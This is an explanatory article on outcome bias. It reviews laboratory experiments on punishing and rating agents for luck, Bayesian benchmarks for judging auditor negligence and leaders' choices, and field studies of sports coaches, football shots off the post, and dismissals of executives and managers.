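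But punishing people is different from rating their thinking. A principal who has lost may take money from the agent because she is disappointed or wants their earnings to be more equal, without believing that he did anything wrong. Baron and Hershey drew the same distinction when they discussed a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster, in which people judged a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was worse. In contrast, participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues assigned more responsibility for the decision after a successful operation than after a failed one.

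Brownback and Kuhn tested some of these explanations by letting 99 people with no stake in the roll pay to punish agents. For these outsiders, too, a lucky roll affected punishment as much as an extra 1.4 standard deviations of effort. They had no losses of their own to be disappointed about. They also had less money than either player, which makes a general wish for equal earnings an unlikely explanation.

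Another 100 people saw an agent's purchases and the roll from one round, then guessed how many numbers he had bought on average over all 13 rounds. A close guess earned them $1. This task is closer to rating the agent, and luck mattered here too. Guesses were 0.16 numbers higher after a win, which was a mistake because the roll provided no information about the agent beyond the purchases they could already see. The effect was small, equivalent to 0.25 standard deviations of effort, compared with 1.4 for luck's effect on punishment. Mistaken beliefs about how hard agents generally try may therefore explain only part of the punishment. Some of the rest could reflect a view that agents should share in the principal's bad luck.

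Principals did little to avoid being influenced by luck. When Brownback and Kuhn let them choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a punishment, about 90% looked if it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents. They may not have foreseen how the roll would affect them, or they may have thought it proper to consider. Agents, by contrast, saw that a lucky roll could help them, and 64% were willing to pay to show one to the principal when they controlled the information.

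Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that people's trust in financial agents depends on investment results even when these are random. An experiment in Loewenfeld's *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024) suggests that judging agents by results can reward bad choices. Agents chose between two lotteries for a principal, who saw the choice and then decided whether to pay a bonus. One lottery was clearly better, but the other was more likely to pay the higher amount on any given occasion.

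An example from his later work shows how this is possible. Three events are equally likely. The better lottery pays £20.80 in the first, £9.80 in the second and £0.90 in the third, while the worse one pays £0.10, £20 and £9. When the prizes are ranked by size, each prize in the better lottery is 80 pence higher than its counterpart in the worse one, yet the worse lottery pays more in two of the three events. A principal who rewards whichever choice paid more will reward the worse choice two times out of three.

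Principals in the 2024 experiment tended to pay bonuses this way, which gave agents a reason to choose the worse lottery. Most agents expected this, but only the more strategically sophisticated ones tended to act on it. Loewenfeld's estimates suggest that each principal either judged entirely by comparing the two results or ignored them. If that is right, an average outcome effect can be a poor description of any individual evaluator.

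Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, planned a larger experiment that also tests whether principals would consider this a mistake. Principals see the incentives their bonuses create and can revise some of their decisions. Those who had made an error should correct it, while those who meant to reward good luck should leave their bonuses alone or tie them more closely to results. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, lists the study as completed, with a target of 880 participants, but in February 2026 it still contained no results.

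### Doubts about the instructions

Subjects may not believe that they know everything the decision maker knew. A student told that a physician had no further information may still assume he had some, because real physicians usually do. A lower rating after the patient's death would then be sensible. Baron and Hershey accepted that this might have happened in their experiments, but answered that the resulting judgment is still biased if the evaluator has no good reason to disbelieve the instructions.

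That answer is reasonable for an invented case, where the description settles the facts and no real scans can contradict it. But a student who doubts the description is making a different mistake from grading the physician on luck. He is reasoning well from a false assumption, like an evaluator whose hindsight bias has raised his estimate of the risk. Distrusting tidy summaries may even serve him well in a real hospital. The medical cases cannot separate these two errors, so they do not show how many students would mark a physician down for a death while fully accepting that he could not have foreseen it.

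The objection is much weaker for the roulette wheel and the die, where it is hard to imagine what the decision maker could have known that the evaluator did not. Someone would have to believe that the man in the $300 gamble had some sense of where the wheel would stop. A few of Baron and Hershey's subjects held roughly this kind of belief about physicians. One wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". For a person who thinks luck is a lasting trait, a win is a reason to trust the winner again, so the mistake is the belief about luck.

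## Measuring the excess against a benchmark and in the field

The roll of a fair die gives no information about the person who bet on it, so it should not change an evaluator's judgment of that person at all. Most results outside the laboratory give some information, so an evaluator can react too much, too little or about right. To tell which, a researcher needs a numerical estimate of how much the result should change the judgment.

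### A benchmark from the evaluator's own beliefs

Bayes' rule gives how far an outcome should shift an evaluator's belief about a decision, based on the evaluator's starting belief and the likelihood ratio. The researcher can ask the evaluator for both, or can set the ratio through the study's design. An evaluator who revises the belief more than the rule allows shows outcome bias, and one who revises it too little shows reverse outcome bias.

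Suppose two jurors hear a lawsuit against an auditor who approved the accounts of a company that later collapsed. Both believe that a collapse is three times as likely if the auditor was negligent, so learning of it should triple the odds they assign to negligence. The first juror starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and should move to 3 to 9, or 25%. The second starts at even odds and should move to 3 to 1, or 75%.

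| | Before the outcome | Justified answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Second juror | 50% | 75% | 70% |

The collapse moved both jurors by 20 points. An experiment that only compared answers with and without the outcome would show the same outcome effect for each, although the first reacted too much and the second too little. But the method takes the starting belief as given. If the second juror started at 50% because he distrusts all accountants, he could still pass the test by moving to 75%.

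### Negligent auditors

Many accounting researchers had treated any outcome effect in judgments of auditors as a bias and looked for ways to reduce it. In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) objected that people generally should judge an auditor more harshly after a bad outcome. They compared each person's reaction with what Bayes' rule required given that person's own prior beliefs. People overestimated the probability of negligence when the Bayesian probability was relatively low and underestimated it when the Bayesian probability was relatively high. Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007) put the crossover at 40% in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, a follow-up that circulated before the first paper appeared in print.

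Peecher and Piercey had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In one commonly used version of the theory's weighting curve, a 10% chance counts as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%, with the change from overweighting to underweighting at a little over a third. A juror whose evidence supports a 10% probability of negligence would therefore be too harsh, and one whose evidence supports 90% would be too lenient. Peecher and Piercey found the pattern both when people knew the outcome and when they didn't, which suggests that it comes at least partly from how people handle probabilities.

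Random error could produce a similar pattern. If people report their prior beliefs imprecisely, some of the highest Bayesian figures will be too high by accident, and people's later answers will tend to fall below those figures. The reverse will happen at the low end. Error of this kind is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in abstract tasks, where vague beliefs about auditing should matter less. But it could make both biases look larger than they are.

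The crossover matters in court because an American civil plaintiff usually has to show that negligence is more likely than not. People are too harsh on the auditor in weak cases, including frivolous ones, and too lenient in cases the plaintiff deserves to win. A juror who puts the probability of negligence at 48% when the evidence supports 55% would clear an auditor who ought to lose.

A remedy that weakens every reaction to the outcome will therefore help in some cases and do harm in others. If an instruction cut both jurors' reactions by a quarter, to 15 points, the first would reach the justified 25%, but the second would stop at 65%, twice as far from the justified answer as before. Grenier and colleagues found that most of the interventions earlier researchers had proposed reduced outcome bias at low probabilities but worsened reverse outcome bias at high ones. They also designed an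 intervention based on prospect theory, which reduced both errors if evaluators received it early in the judging process.

### Leaders whose choices nobody sees

In two experiments at the University of Melbourne, economists set the probabilities of success and asked what people infer about a leader when they see the result but not the choice. The first experiment had 282 participants in groups of three. Each group's leader received 300 units of experimental money, worth 30 Australian dollars, and chose between two investments on the group's behalf. One cost the leader 250 units and had a 75% chance of success, and the other cost 50 units and had a 25% chance. In the main version, each group member received 250 units after a success and 50 after a failure.

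Choosing the expensive investment was generous. It raised each person's expected share by 100 units, half of the 200-unit difference between success and failure, but cost the leader an extra 200. The leader therefore gave up 100 units on average so that the other two could gain 100 each.

The other members estimated the probability that the leader had chosen the expensive investment, first without knowing the result and then supposing that it had succeeded or failed. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a small payment. Success was three times as likely after the expensive choice, so a success should have tripled the odds they gave to that choice, and a failure should have divided those odds by three. When the computer picked the leader at random, the average starting belief was 46%. A member with that belief should have moved to 72% after a success and to 22% after a failure.

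The economists measured departures from Bayes' rule by fitting an equation to the logarithms of the odds:

after a success: log odds = d × (earlier log odds) + g × log 3

after a failure: log odds = d × (earlier log odds) − b × log 3

Someone who follows the rule has d, g and b all equal to 1. In the experiment, d was below 1, so members gave too little weight to their prior beliefs, an error known as base-rate neglect. The value of g was also below 1, which means members put successes down to luck too readily and gave leaders too little credit. The value of b was statistically indistinguishable from 1, so members took failures as seriously as they should have.

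Base-rate neglect could still make a member unfair to a leader who failed. A member who was 80% sure that the leader was generous had odds of 4 to 1, which a failure should have cut to 4 to 3, or 57%. If d were 0.5 for that member, the odds would fall to 2 to 3, or 40%, even though she gave the failure itself the right weight.

The people who gave too little credit for success were mainly those who had chosen the cheap investment when they made the leader's decision themselves. Those who had chosen the expensive one responded to successes much as Bayes' rule requires. The economists attribute this to people using their own conduct as a guide to other people's. In the second experiment, 198 people acted only as members and said afterwards what they would have done as leaders. The same tendency appeared, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

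The main analysis of the first experiment left out about a quarter of the participants because they had often changed their beliefs in the wrong direction or had never changed them. Suspecting them of carelessness may have been reasonable, but someone who never responds to an informative result also shows extreme reverse outcome bias. Leaving such people out could make evaluators look more responsive than they were.

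Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found the opposite error in experiments on performance, where people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance. The results may differ because one concerned judgments of generosity and the other judgments of ability. The Melbourne result also seems at odds with Brownback and Kuhn's guessing task, in which an uninformative die roll still shifted people's guesses slightly. Both results would make sense if people give outcomes moderate weight and pay little attention to how informative they are.

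### Looking for luck in the field

Researchers who study real coaches or company boards rarely know what those people believed beforehand, so they can't calculate a benchmark for each one. Instead, they look for situations where the justified reaction to an outcome is close to zero. Their standard is the informativeness principle, which the economist Bengt Holmström set out in 1979. It holds that rewards should depend on a signal only as far as it adds to what the employer knows about the agent's conduct. For example, an umbrella seller's takings depend on both effort and rain. The seller doesn't control the rain, but a sensible employer would still consider it because it helps show how much of the takings came from effort.

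In sport, knowing who won often adds little information once the score is known. A coach learns almost the same thing from a one-point loss as from a one-point win. If he nevertheless reacts quite differently to the two, he is probably giving the result too much weight. This approach is much better at finding outcome bias than reverse outcome bias, because nobody can react too little when no reaction is warranted.

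Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, turned this idea into a model. A coach has two game plans and isn't sure which is better. With the better plan his team's average margin is h points, with the worse one it is l, and in both cases the variance is σ². After a game that ends with margin P, Bayes' rule multiplies his odds that the current plan is the better one by:

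exp[(h − l)(2P − h − l) / 2σ²]

This ignores the possibility that the better plan changes between games. Suppose h is 3, l is −3 and σ is 12. A one-point win multiplies the odds by 1.04 and a one-point loss by 0.96, so a coach who starts with odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of his plan should keep it either way. A 20-point loss multiplies them by 0.43, so he should switch. In the model, a biased coach also multiplies the odds by some factor k after any win and divides them by k after any loss, although the margin already shows who won. If k is 1.5, the one-point win raises his odds to 1.9, but the one-point loss lowers them to 0.8, so he abandons the plan.

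The model therefore predicts a jump in strategy changes between narrow wins and narrow losses. In this first version of the study, Lefgren and colleagues examined 5,661 professional American football games over 25 seasons, measuring strategy by how often each team passed the ball. Teams changed strategy less after narrow wins than after narrow losses. Coaches also reacted as much to results they should have expected as to surprises, and revised their attacking strategy when the defence had failed.

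The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* moved to basketball. Price writes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, across more than 20,000 games in the NBA, the main American professional league, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a release from the economists' university, gives a larger difference: coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may define a narrow game differently.

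Coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck. A team usually gets about 25 free throws in a game and makes 75% of them, and the other side can do little to affect its accuracy. When opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. Price reports that no coach's opponents had consistently low percentages, as they would if he told his players to foul the worst shooters. Betting markets did not predict which team would be luckier at the free-throw line either. The free-throw result is cleaner evidence than the comparison of close games, though the effect is small.

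These coaches were judging their own strategies, so they had no reason to suspect that the decision maker knew something they didn't. The inference that Hershey and Baron defended therefore doesn't apply. But a coach could still learn something from a narrow loss that the score doesn't show, such as that a tired starter lost his man on the last play. As evidence against this, Price points out that teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. The later games are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, since a change of line-up might have fixed a real problem. The economists estimate that such changes made things worse, adding about one loss per team each season.

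Neither comparison shows why a coach made the change. He may know the loss was bad luck but make the change anyway to satisfy an owner or an angry crowd. BYU News also reports that coaches made the opposite error, reacting too little when their team barely won a game it should have won easily. Such a narrow win is evidence that something is wrong, and a coach who treats it as a success is ignoring the margin.

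### Shots that hit the post

Judgments of other people are closer to the problem Hershey and Baron raised. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football (soccer) shots that hit the frame of the goal, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring ones taken within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch. According to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*, the matched shots showed no visible difference in skill, but journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. The scorers did not play better afterwards in a way that would explain this.

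A few centimetres can reflect skill as well as luck. A better player may hit the inside of the post slightly more often than the outside, and matching shots on location does not capture everything about how he struck the ball. Any such difference is probably too small to justify much higher ratings. The ratings are also harder to interpret because a journalist may be scoring a player's contribution to the match, and a lucky goal counts as much as any other. Extra playing time is better evidence of a mistaken judgment, because it depends on what the coach expects from the player next. Still, both measures concern a player's performance more than his decisions.

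### Ratings and dismissals

Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. After narrow losses, coaches lowered the ratings sharply and turnover among the players tripled. If one player's mistake decided a close game, a coach who saw it has a reason to lower that player's rating, but it is much harder to see why the mistake should lower ratings across the team.

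The bias was stronger when coaches based their ratings on less complete objective measures. A sensible evaluator would also rely more on results in that case, because they can provide information he lacks. But a narrow result provides very little of it, so Ferguson's finding suggests that coaches apply a reasonable habit where it doesn't work.

Other studies have found similar effects in dismissals. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (Flepp, 2021) concluded that company boards show outcome bias when they remove chief executives. *Outcome Bias under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) found that pressure to perform increased the bias in dismissals of managers, mostly in cases of bad luck.

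The economist Jan van Ours examined every change of manager during the season in Europe's five biggest football leagues from 2017/18 to 2024/25. He judged the quality of play by expected goals, which add up the chance of scoring from each shot a team takes, and by the points that bookmakers' odds implied. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary, *Irrational managerial changes remain the norm in Europe’s top football leagues*, dismissals followed bad results, while the quality of play just before them made little or no difference. The summary attributes improvement after a dismissal to chance. An unlucky team's results tend to recover whoever is in charge, which can make the dismissal look like a good decision.

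Clubs know things about their managers that shot statistics don't include, such as whether the players still listen to them. But if that private knowledge drove most dismissals, it would be surprising if dismissals followed results so closely and the quality of play so little. Other motives are harder to rule out. A club may know that its manager was unlucky and sack him anyway to calm its supporters.
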